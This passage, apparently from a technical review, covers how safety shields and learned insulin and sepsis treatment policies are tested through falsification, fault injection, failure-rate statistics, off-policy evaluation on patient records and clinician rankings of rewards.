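Some faults appear only when a particular meal, dose and sensor error occur in a certain order, and random proposals may never produce that combination. Falsification is an automated search for such combinations. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. A program then gives each simulated run a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement.

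For the requirement that glucose always stays at or above 70 mg/dL, the score is the lowest reading minus 70. A run with a lowest reading of 95 scores 25, one that reaches 72 scores 2, and one that reaches 64 scores −6 and breaks the requirement. The scores show that the second run came much closer to failing than the first, which a pass-or-fail test would not show. The program therefore makes small changes to the meals and doses in the second run and tries again.

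The same method works for requirements about duration. If glucose must never stay below 70 for three hours, the program finds the highest reading in each three-hour window and subtracts 70. The score for the run is the lowest of these results.

Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues applied this method to an overnight insulin system in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*. An earlier version of the system had done well in clinical trials. Its software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, shuts off the pump if the prediction is 80 mg/dL or below, and can add insulin if it is 150 or above. The system has no learned policy, but the shutoff acts as a shield. The researchers connected the actual control software, about 900 lines of code, to a simulated patient and used a search tool called S-TaLiRo to look for meals, doses and sensor errors that would break ten requirements.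 The tool found violations of eight, and for the other two it returned the runs that came closest to a violation.

*In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* shows two violations that S-TaLiRo found in a predictive shutoff system. In one, the pump resumed insulin while glucose was low, and in the other it stopped insulin while glucose was high. The rules that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe could produce the first violation, because they end a shutoff once the pump has been off for 120 of the previous 150 minutes, or for three hours in total, even if glucose is still low. These rules limit how long a false alarm can leave a patient without insulin, so the first violation may reflect a difficult design choice rather than a coding error.

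Someone has to judge whether each violation is realistic, because the search may have combined meals and doses that no patient would produce. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave a method for scoring the likelihood of violations to future work, but they used the violations to propose changes to the software. The search found no violations of two requirements. These remain unproven, since it tried only some of the possible inputs and the patient model left out exercise.

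The score also affects what the search finds. Readings of 40 and 210 mg/dL are both 30 mg/dL outside the target range, so a score in mg/dL treats them as equally bad, although 40 is an emergency. The dissertation *Improving Robustness Falsification for Medical Device Software* looks for ways to make the search more sensitive to low glucose. One option is to measure danger with the risk index, which is about 36 at 40 mg/dL and 14 at 210.

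Limits on total time are also awkward to express in ordinary temporal logic. Several short lows can add up to a long time in danger even if none breaks a limit on continuous time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic (2025)* extends the language to cover such totals. A requirement might allow at most 6 of the 36 readings in a three-hour window to be below 70 mg/dL. Three lows of 15 minutes each would break it, because they produce nine low readings in total.

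The paper applied requirements of this kind to an artificial pancreas, using three-hour and six-hour windows and updating the score during the run. A monitor can sometimes confirm a pass before the window ends. If only four readings have been low and two remain, the example requirement can no longer fail.

### Breaking the sensor, the pump or the software

In fault injection, testers break a component on purpose and watch how the rest of the device responds. They might freeze the sensor at its last reading, make it read 30 mg/dL too high, or make the pump deliver the same dose twice.

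In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou and Ren (2022) modelled their faults on recalls and adverse events reported to the FDA. This is a sensible source because it includes failures that the designers might not have imagined. They conclude that the controller was resilient under hazardous conditions. They also report that two controllers kept glucose in a safe region for an average of 93.5% and 79.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% in the clinical trial whose patients the testbed imitated. Those averages measure overall glucose control, so testers need a separate result for each fault to judge a shield.

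Venugopalan and colleagues injected faults into the software of a physical insulin pump attached to a stuffed animal. They altered the driver, the program that turns dosing commands into messages for the pump, so that it added, dropped or changed commands. A separate check compared the messages with the original commands and caught every manipulation. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person. The false-alarm test was important because a check that rejected every message would also have caught every manipulation.

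An attempt to prove parts of the software correct uncovered nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were sound. The bugs were in places such as user settings, which interacted with those algorithms in subtle ways. Testers who inject faults only into sensors and pumps would miss this kind of error.

### How much a clean record proves

If a shield fails in a proportion p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 runs, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

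Supporting a claim of one failure in a million one-day runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At two seconds per simulated day, they would take 69 days on one processor or about 17 hours on a hundred. A predictive shield makes each run slower because it makes a forecast for every candidate dose. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the same evaluation took 33 to 41 times as long with the predictive shield as without one. The delay matters less in a device that makes one decision every five minutes, but it reduces the number of tests a team can run.

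If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,750 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. If the designers repair the shield, repeating the same runs shows only that the repair works in those cases. They need a fresh set of runs to support the claim, because they have now seen the test.

The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the device. Three thousand runs on ten virtual patients test only ten patients, 300 times each. If the shield failed for one patient in five, a random group of ten would still include none of those patients about 11% of the time, and more runs on the same ten would not reveal the failure.

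The formula doesn't apply to falsification either, because the search chooses its runs deliberately. A search that finds no violation is reassuring, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Random runs can estimate that rate but are slow to find rare faults, so a team has reason to use both methods.

Test results for a shield or controller that sometimes fails need a confidence interval as well as an average. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems (2019)* describes a search for insulin controllers with at least a 95% probability of meeting a safety requirement. The 99% confidence interval for a PID controller ran from 94.2% to 99.2%. The true probability may well be above 95%, but the paper does not count the controller as meeting the target because the interval extends below 95%.

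Testing the shield alone makes small failure rates much easier to study. If a policy makes one dangerous proposal in 10,000 patient-days, a test of the whole device needs about 30 million patient-days to produce 3,000 of them. A hostile program can produce them in 3,000 runs. If the shield stops them all, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which suggests that a dangerous dose would reach the patient less than once in 10 million patient-days. This calculation assumes that the policy's dangerous proposals are no harder to catch than the hostile program's, and that nothing causes a dangerous proposal and a miss at the same time.

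### Eight algorithms on unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues tested their shield with trained policies instead of hostile ones. They trained the policies in one-day runs, using one virtual patient for each age group and diabetes type. They then tested each policy for seven days on nine new patients from the same group, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

Without the shield, CPO (constrained policy optimization), one of the stronger algorithms, kept its training patients in range 87.3% of the time but new patients only 76.7%. Its average risk index was 4.1 for the training patients and 5.7 for the new ones. The training targets included a risk index below 5 and time in range above 80%, so CPO met both for the training patients but missed both for the new ones.

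The predictive shield recovered much of the loss:

| Patients | Average change in time in range, all eight algorithms | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | −0.2 | +8.1 |
| Type 2 with a pump | +7.8 points | +2.0 | +14.2 |
| Type 2 without a pump | +4.4 points | +0.7 | +11.8 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 patients. That figure is close to the 6.06-point average for the six algorithms that improved, but it leaves out the two that got slightly worse. The pattern across algorithms is stronger evidence than any single gain, because each algorithm's result comes from three seeds and is uncertain. For example, RCPO gained 12.7 points in type 2 patients with pumps, but the standard deviation of its shielded result was 10.5.

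In patients without pumps, the shield made glucose more variable for three algorithms, raising the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose sharply. Their event counts fit that explanation. With TRPO-Lag, one of the three, low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% and high ones rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

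They also compared the predictive shield with one that follows fixed rules. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the fixed-rule shield forces rescue carbohydrate and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a correction dose if fewer than 2 units are still active. The table shows results for type 1 patients with two of the algorithms. (They come from a separate set of averages, so the gains differ slightly from those above.)

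| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

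A shield can do well on its own requirement and still make treatment worse. The fixed-rule shield allowed fewer glucose lows than the predictive shield with all eight algorithms, so a tester who counted only lows would choose it. But it raised the overall risk index with all eight compared with no shield, and its over-corrections made glucose more variable with seven of them.

The predictive shield had a smaller version of this problem. In type 1 patients, it reduced lows for all eight algorithms, but Kwon and colleagues' figures show slightly more highs for four of them, including PPO-Lag. They write that it reduced both for every algorithm.

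PCPO's training had failed, and neither shield raised its time in range above about 35% in type 1 patients. Kwon and colleagues suggest that fixed rules can work better than prediction when the policy is this poor. In their results, fixed rules did better with PCPO only in type 2 patients without pumps, and only slightly (47% against 45%).

In another experiment, simulated patients followed only 75% or 50% of the recommendations. The shield's average gain across the eight algorithms was 3.2 points at both levels, down from 4.9 with full compliance. These gains may be overstated, because Kwon and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range.

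### Switching each part on and off

In the experiments of Venugopalan and colleagues, the policy is either good or hostile and the shield is either on or off. The table gives average time in range for the same virtual patients and scenarios.

| Policy | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Hostile | 0% | 78.2% |

The shield lowered the good policy's result by 1.6 points, through needless interventions, and raised the hostile policy's by 78. Testing a single combination of policy and shield would not show both effects. The loss with the good policy was 2.9 points for adolescents and 0.6 for adults, so an average can obscure that the shield is too strict for one group.

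The simple controller achieved 82.5% by itself. The good policy with the shield did 4.4 points better, so the learned model was worth having. The hostile policy with the shield did 4.3 points worse than the simple controller, which is a rough measure of the harm a bad policy could still do within the shield's limits.

A team can adapt this design to test a reward by training one policy on the reward and another on clinical measures, then running each with the shield on and off. If the two policies do equally well with the shield on but the first does much worse with it off, the shield is hiding a fault in the reward. If the first does worse in both conditions, either the harm isn't on the shield's list or the shield isn't preventing it. Tests with hostile proposals can help distinguish these two causes.

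### Training with the shield running

A shield that runs during training changes what the policy learns. It can limit the learner to a list of permitted actions (masking) or overwrite unsafe proposals (replacement). A third method, projection, moves an unsafe dose to the nearest permitted one and suits doses on a continuous scale. If the policy proposes 5 units and the limit is 1.2, the patient receives 1.2.

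Könighofer and colleagues explain that masking is easy to add if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several do. Replacement works with almost any algorithm, but it can slow exploration because the learner tries fewer of the actions it proposes. Replacing an action with a similar one, or with the learner's second choice, reduces this problem.

Replacement can also train the policy to propose doses that the shield rejects. Suppose the policy proposes 5 units, the shield delivers 1, and glucose stays in range. If the training program credits the good result to the 5-unit proposal, the policy learns to propose 5 units more often. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose. With projection, every proposal above the limit leads to the same delivered dose, so the policy can't learn from the results that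 20 units is worse than 2.

In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. They trained it five times with a mask and five times without. With the mask, the drone never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time. Without it, the drone crashed many times before reaching a similar reward. In their experiment with wind, described earlier, masks that allowed a small risk of a crash also led to faster learning than no mask or a mask that allowed no risk.

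These results support masking in small grids that the shield's model can describe well. A patient's body is much harder to model. Both experiments used masks, so they don't show how masking compares with replacement or projection. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalise.

A team can measure how much a policy relies on its shield by training two policies on the same reward, one with the shield and one without, and then testing both with the shield switched off. If the policy trained with the shield is much less safe in this test, it relies on the shield to prevent some unsafe actions. That may be acceptable in a device whose shield is always on, but it makes a shield failure more serious.

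Changing the shield can also invalidate earlier tests of the policy. According to Könighofer and colleagues, learning algorithms that settle on a policy without a shield also settle on one with a shield, as long as its corrections stay fixed. The policy learns from how the patient and the shield respond together. If the designers later relax a limit, the policy is working under conditions it did not train on, and doses that the shield always stopped may now go through. The team therefore has to retest the policy as well as the shield.

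After changing the reward, the team has to train a new policy and repeat the on-off test. Earlier results from hostile proposals still hold if the shield forbids actions outright. They may not hold if the shield only makes flagged actions less likely, as the one by Kwon and colleagues does, because its effect depends on how likely the new policy is to choose those actions without the shield. If the sensor or pump is replaced with a new one, the team has to repeat both sets of tests.

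### Interventions as a warning about the reward

The record of interventions shows which doses the policy would have given without the shield. If the shield changes 2% of proposals after 1 million training steps, 6% after 3 million and 15% after 5 million, while the reward keeps rising, then the reward is probably pushing the policy towards dangerous doses, even if every virtual patient stays safe. The team should first check that the training program credits the right doses, because the same trend can appear when the program credits the policy's proposed dose with the results of the shield's replacement. Repeating the training without the shield would help to separate the two causes.

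Comparing rates between policies is less reliable. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the predictive shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven better algorithms but in only 17% for PCPO, the worst. The fixed-rule shield intervened more often for PCPO (31%) than for the others (19% to 26%). Ranking the policies by how rarely the predictive shield intervened would therefore have put PCPO first.

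Evaluators should also break the rate down by cause and size. At 28%, a shield that checks a decision every five minutes intervenes about 80 times a day. Many of those interventions may be needless, and trimming a dose by a tenth of a unit is very different from stopping an overdose. Rerunning each case with the original dose would show which interventions prevented harm.

Designers sometimes subtract reward for proposed actions that the shield classifies as risky, which Könighofer and colleagues describe as a way to guide learning. Because this penalty directly trains the policy to avoid interventions, a low intervention rate becomes weaker evidence about the rest of the reward. The penalty may be offsetting other terms that favour dangerous actions. The intervention rate also can't reveal a harm that the shield doesn't check for, as with the policy that held glucose at 240 mg/dL.

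### Faults that defeat both parts

Suppose a sensor reads 25 mg/dL too high, so the policy and the shield both receive a reading of 90 when true glucose is 65. The policy proposes a small dose. The shield starts its forecast from 90, predicts a low point of 82 and permits the dose, although the true low point will be about 57. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault defeated both parts even though each worked as designed.

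Smaller errors can also matter. In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, the sensor's scale can drift by up to 10% in either direction. If it reads 10% too high, a reading of 80 mg/dL corresponds to a true value of about 73. The drift alone uses up 7 of the 10 mg/dL in the shield's safety margin, before any prediction error.

The figure of one dangerous dose in 10 million patient-days came from multiplying the rate of dangerous proposals by the shield's miss rate, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a sensor fault makes the policy propose a dangerous dose and the shield miss it once in 100,000 patient-days, dangerous doses reach patients about 100 times as often as calculated.

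Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem if they all use the same sensor. The second safeguard in Venugopalan and colleagues' system compares the measured fall in glucose with the fall expected from the insulin given. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, the device stops insulin, and if this lasts over two hours, it hands control to the patient. A third safeguard extends the trend of the last 20 minutes to warn the patient of a coming low. A sensor frozen at 140 mg/dL shows no fall, so neither safeguard would respond while true glucose dropped. Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered sensors from the attacks they consider.

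A shared simulator can cause the same kind of failure. Kwon and colleagues trained the shield's predictor on 15 days of glucose records for each patient group, generated by the same simulator they used to train and test the policies. If simulated insulin wore off too quickly, the policy could learn to dose too often and the predictor could learn to underestimate how severe lows would be. Testing on more of the simulator's virtual patients would not expose the error.

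Limits shared by the reward and the shield are easier to overlook, because using the same clinical standard throughout a device looks like good practice. Some people with diabetes stop feeling the symptoms of low glucose, and their doctors may want to keep them well above 70 mg/dL. If the reward and the shield both treat 70 as the bottom of the safe range, the policy may aim too low for such a patient, and the shield will not correct this.

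Testers can look for these faults by listing every sensor, model and limit that the two parts share, then corrupting each one while the whole device runs. For a sensor fault, they could repeat the 3,000 hostile proposals with every reading 10% too high and compare the number of misses. They would also need to run the trained policy with the same error to see whether it starts proposing dangerous doses when the shield is least able to catch them.

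## What patient records and clinicians' judgement can show

Records of real treatment can expose errors that all of a simulator's virtual patients share. But they contain only the treatments clinicians chose. Most research using these records concerns intensive care, where staff record vital signs, doses and outcomes around the clock.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old treatment

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past treatment to estimate how well a different policy would have worked. Its most common form, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients who received what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that clinicians would.

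Suppose clinicians give patients in a certain condition a high dose of fluid 20% of the time and a low dose 80% of the time. The new policy would give the high dose 60% of the time. Survival earns a reward of 100 and death −100, and the records contain two patients:

| Patient | Recorded dose | Outcome | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Survived | 100 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
| B | Low | Died | −100 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

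The basic estimate multiplies each reward by its weight and averages the results, which gives (300 − 50)/2 = 125, although no policy can earn more than 100. A common correction divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 250/3.5, or about 71. The new policy looks far better than the clinicians, who averaged 0, mainly because patient A counts six times as much as patient B.

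Real studies have thousands of patients, but when the weights are uneven, the estimate can depend mostly on a few of them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision. Researchers calculate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 1.3 for these two patients.

Long treatments make this worse, because the weights from successive decisions multiply. If a policy always takes its top choice, the weight on a patient's record drops to zero at the first decision where the clinician did something else, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) points out. If clinicians agreed with the policy 60% of the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 27,000 would have treatment that matched it for 20 decisions in a row, and that patient's outcome would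 have a weight of about 27,000.

Estimates are therefore least reliable where the new policy does what clinicians rarely did, which is also where it might improve on them. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes an extreme case, a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are critically ill and 10 of those 20 die, while the other 80 patients all survive. Clinicians treated all 20, so those patients get a weight of zero. The corrected survival estimate uses only the other 80 and is therefore 100%, compared with 90% in the records.

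Some methods combine the weights with a model that predicts rewards, but they still depend on the effective sample size, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021). *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four weighting methods on sepsis records, including two of these combined methods, and judged all four unreliable for that problem. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by training a separate model to predict the long-run reward of one fixed policy, but it still has to extrapolate the results of treatments that are rare in the records.

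Clinicians could fill some of the gaps in patient records by estimating what would have happened under other treatments. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tested this idea in a sepsis simulator, using datasets of 1,000 courses of treatment each. With ideal estimates, the effective sample size was 994. Real clinicians would be less accurate, especially about treatments they never use.

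Some early studies used no weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes one that recommended hourly glucose targets for 5,565 patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Its developers plotted mortality against the learner's own scores and estimated from the plot that following the targets would cut deaths within 90 days from 31% to 24.7%. But patients who are less ill probably score higher and survive more often whatever their glucose target, so the plot can't show that the targets save lives. The review also reports that the vast majority of randomised trials in critical care have had negative findings, which makes such a large benefit surprising.

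### A wrong reward can approve its own policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a policy would have earned, using a definition of reward that somebody has to choose. Suppose the reward in the two-patient example were designed to save fluid and ignored survival, giving 100 for a low dose and 0 for a high one. A policy that always gives the low dose has a weight of 0 for patient A and 1.25 for patient B. Its corrected estimate is 100, the highest possible, and comes entirely from patient B, who died. The estimate is accurate for this reward, so collecting more records would not reveal that the reward is badly chosen.

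Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues note in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) that developers typically train and evaluate with a single reward. The researchers tried several on records of 1,118 intensive care admissions for Covid-19. Their policies chose two ventilator settings, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. The reward had an interim part for better gas exchange and a final part for survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Nobody knew how to balance the two parts, so they trained policies with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

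Researchers trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first. The researchers then evaluated each of those policies with the five weightings it had not trained on, and 44% proved suboptimal.

This cross-evaluation tests how much a policy's apparent success depends on a reward weighting that is still unsettled. A policy that does well only under the weighting it was trained on isn't necessarily bad, since that weighting might be the right one. But a team that can't defend that weighting over the others has little reason to trust the policy.

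Passing is limited evidence because all six rewards use the same terms, so changing the weights will not reveal a harm that those terms omit. The team also tested so many policies on about 335 held-out admissions that some will suit those particular patients by chance. Roggeveen and colleagues inspected the policies directly as well, and found that one model with excellent estimates was biased against a particular combination of high pressure and high oxygen. They thought this bias could disqualify it from clinical use.

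One of the two policies from each model had a restriction somewhat like a shield. While a patient is on the ventilator, the policy may move each setting by only one band at each hourly step. The restriction doesn't use the reward, but it limits only the size of a change and doesn't check actions against a list of harms. A policy can still go from the lowest pressure band to the highest in three steps. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction can also block a large increase that a patient needs at once.

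### When the estimate changes but the goal does not

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs for preventing further clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. Importance weighting reduced the effective sample to about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), well below 0.167, the smallest improvement on the same scale that matters to a patient.

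Rhee then subtracted the disability and deterioration that a model had predicted using each patient's condition before treatment. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. Rhee concludes that the original reward did not separate how well treatment worked from how ill patients were.

The reward may not have caused the drop. Subtracting a prediction made from the patient's starting condition lowers every policy's true average score by the same amount, so it can't change the true gap between two policies. The drop must have another cause, such as errors in training or estimation that the raw outcome made worse. Rhee also removed separate terms for death and near-full recovery at the same step, which did change the goal. The comparison is still a useful check for other teams if they change nothing else. If subtracting the prediction changes the estimated advantage, the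 estimate isn't reliable enough to support a claim of better treatment.

### AI Clinician and four hazardous scenarios

The best-known system of this kind is AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Importance weighting suggested that its policy would save more lives than clinicians did. After Jeter and colleagues criticised the work, the developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They found no sign that the evaluation favoured the least sick patients, but agreed that off-policy evaluation is a very difficult problem.

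Later work tested the system against written hazards, which doesn't require estimating a long-run reward. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios in which a patient probably receives too much or too little of a drug. They then counted how often clinicians had acted that way in the records:

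| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, much accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

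In three scenarios, AI Clinician recommended hazardous decisions less often than clinicians made them. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Overall, clinicians made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079.

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, which had depended only on survival at 90 days, by subtracting 30 points for each hazardous decision. The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than clinicians. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. As expected with a penalty, the change made hazardous recommendations less common but did not eliminate them. A shield that enforced the four rules would have blocked all 18,929.

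The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was about 0. Festor and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on the reward, so the fall partly reflects the new penalties. Scoring both policies on the same reward would have separated the effect of the penalties on the score from the effect of the change in policy. The figures also look implausible. If survival earned 100 and death −100, as in the glucose-target study, a value of 99.5 would mean that nearly everyone survived, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died. In that study, which used the same database, 31% died.

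The scenarios measure something more concrete than an estimated reward, but they cover only the hazards the experts chose. Festor and colleagues list some they left out, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

### Judging a policy by another formula or a learned patient

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) had large language models write candidate rewards for sepsis treatment, ventilation and dialysis. Their method, medR, uses patient records to score each candidate before any policy trains on it. The survival score measures how well a patient's total reward tracks survival and stable organ function. The confidence score is lower if the reward gives more credit to patients whose measurements are out of date. The competence score is higher if the reward favours patients who improve on small doses.

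These scores can rule out poor candidate rewards with little effort. A reward that is higher when patients die would fail the survival test. But a reward can track survival just because healthier patients earn more of it under any treatment, so a high score doesn't show that good treatment earns more reward than bad treatment.

Xu and colleagues compared the trained policies using importance weighting and a reward written by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that had no part in the training. In sepsis, the medR policy scored −12.4, the clinicians −54.5 and a policy trained only on survival −45.3. Using a separate reward is better than scoring a policy with the reward it was trained on, but the language models behind the two rewards may make the same errors about good treatment. In dialysis, with only 857 patients, medR scored −34.7 and the survival-only policy −35.0. The confidence intervals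 were more than 30 points wide, so the study did not show a real difference between these two policies.

They also measured how often each policy agreed with clinicians whose patients survived. In sepsis, the medR policy agreed in about 28% of hourly decisions. If these agreements were independent, the policy would match a clinician for five hours in a row about once in 600 attempts, leaving few matching sequences for importance weighting. Agreement is also a doubtful goal, because some patients survive poor treatment and a better policy would sometimes have to disagree with clinicians.

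Another approach is to learn a simulated patient from the records. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* for temporary heart pumps, which doctors turn down in steps as the heart recovers. They had records of 379 patients, but few were unstable at low pump levels, so they rejected importance weighting and instead trained a neural network to predict how a patient would respond over six hours.

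In this learned patient, Tumay and colleagues' policy scored 0.69 on a measure of blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, compared with 0.56 for the doctors' recorded choices. The policy had trained on a reward that included this measure and the study's two others, for abrupt changes and well-timed weaning, so the result shows that training worked but not that the reward describes good weaning. Tumay and colleagues say that intensive care doctors have not yet reviewed the measures. The learned patient is also probably least accurate for unstable patients at low pump levels, the situation that weaning too early creates.

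In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) restricted training to situations that sepsis records cover and added a safety cost constraint. They report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians. If mortality under clinicians were 31%, this reduction would bring it down to about 7%. With an estimate that large, researchers should check the method before crediting the treatment.

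### Asking clinicians to rank courses of treatment

Clinicians can also test a reward directly by judging which of two treatment courses is better. Developers then check whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. Unlike the reward distances described earlier, this needs no reference formula. It also avoids inferring the goal from what clinicians did, which usually means assuming that they acted almost optimally. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in practice, and presents a method that learns a reward from comparisons instead.

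Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

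As an example, a clinician might rank four one-day courses of insulin treatment, which developers then score with the insulin-saving reward:

| Course | Insulin used | Clinician's rank | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 120 mg/dL | 40 units | 1 | 3 |
| In range except after meals | 36 units | 2 | 2 |
| Steady 240 mg/dL | 20 units | 3 | 1 |
| Severe low overnight | 48 units | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings agree on the three pairs that include the severe low and disagree on the other three, so the coefficient is 0. Without the course at a steady 240, the coefficient would be 0.33, and the reward would look better than it is. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including clearly different kinds of courses, for instance by taking them from partly trained agents.

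The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it can be fairly high even when the reward gets one pair seriously wrong. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example from Knox and MacGlashan, in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The reward ranks five of six pairs as a typical person would, for a coefficient of 0.67. In the sixth pair, it ranks a trip with a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked. It would do so for any crash risk below one in six, the point at which the expected gain (10 × 5/6) equals the expected loss (50 × 1/6).

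A clinician can check an insulin reward in the same way. Suppose a night in range scores 10, a night at 200 mg/dL scores 0 and a severe low scores −50. A treatment with almost a one-in-six risk of a severe low, and a night in range otherwise, then scores higher than one that leaves the patient at 200. Few clinicians would agree to that, and they can reject the weights before anyone trains a policy. According to Muslimani and colleagues, Knox and MacGlashan's methods detect whether a reward conflicts with people's preferences, but not by how much. They also cite a survey by Knox and colleagues, which found that designers of driving rewards commonly add shaping bonuses. Any such bonus in a medical reward deserves a separate check, because it can change which course of treatment scores higher.

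The courses in each pair should start from the same condition. Muslimani and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based bonus is certain to leave the coefficient unchanged only if they do. Using the same starting condition also keeps clinicians from preferring a course merely because the patient was healthier at the start.

The evidence for the coefficient comes from outside medicine. In a simple grid game, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards, and picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score. Ranking 12 courses, which gives 66 pairs, produced coefficients close to those from 1,200 courses. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game it took about 100 comparisons before the coefficient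 predicted preferences between trained agents comfortably better than guessing. A medical team would have to find out how many comparisons it needs.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards to learning them. A team that fits a reward to clinicians' rankings has to keep some rankings out of the fitting and test on those, or the test will only show that the reward matches the rankings it was fitted to. Clinicians can judge only what is in the records, and a patient might rank the courses differently.

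### What records show about a shield

Developers can run a shield's rules over old records to see how often it would have intervened, and for which patients. If the first hazardous scenario described by Festor and colleagues had been a shield rule, it would have overruled clinicians in more than half of the cases of low blood pressure. The patients affected tended to be less ill than others with low pressure, which Festor and colleagues suggest may be why clinicians tolerated the low pressure.

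Some of the other decisions that the rules label hazardous were probably deliberate too. Despite efforts to exclude them, the records are likely to include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat. After some kinds of brain haemorrhage, doctors raise blood pressure above normal on purpose. A shield that can't identify these patients would interfere with sound decisions. Searching records is a good way to find such groups before the shield is used in a hospital.

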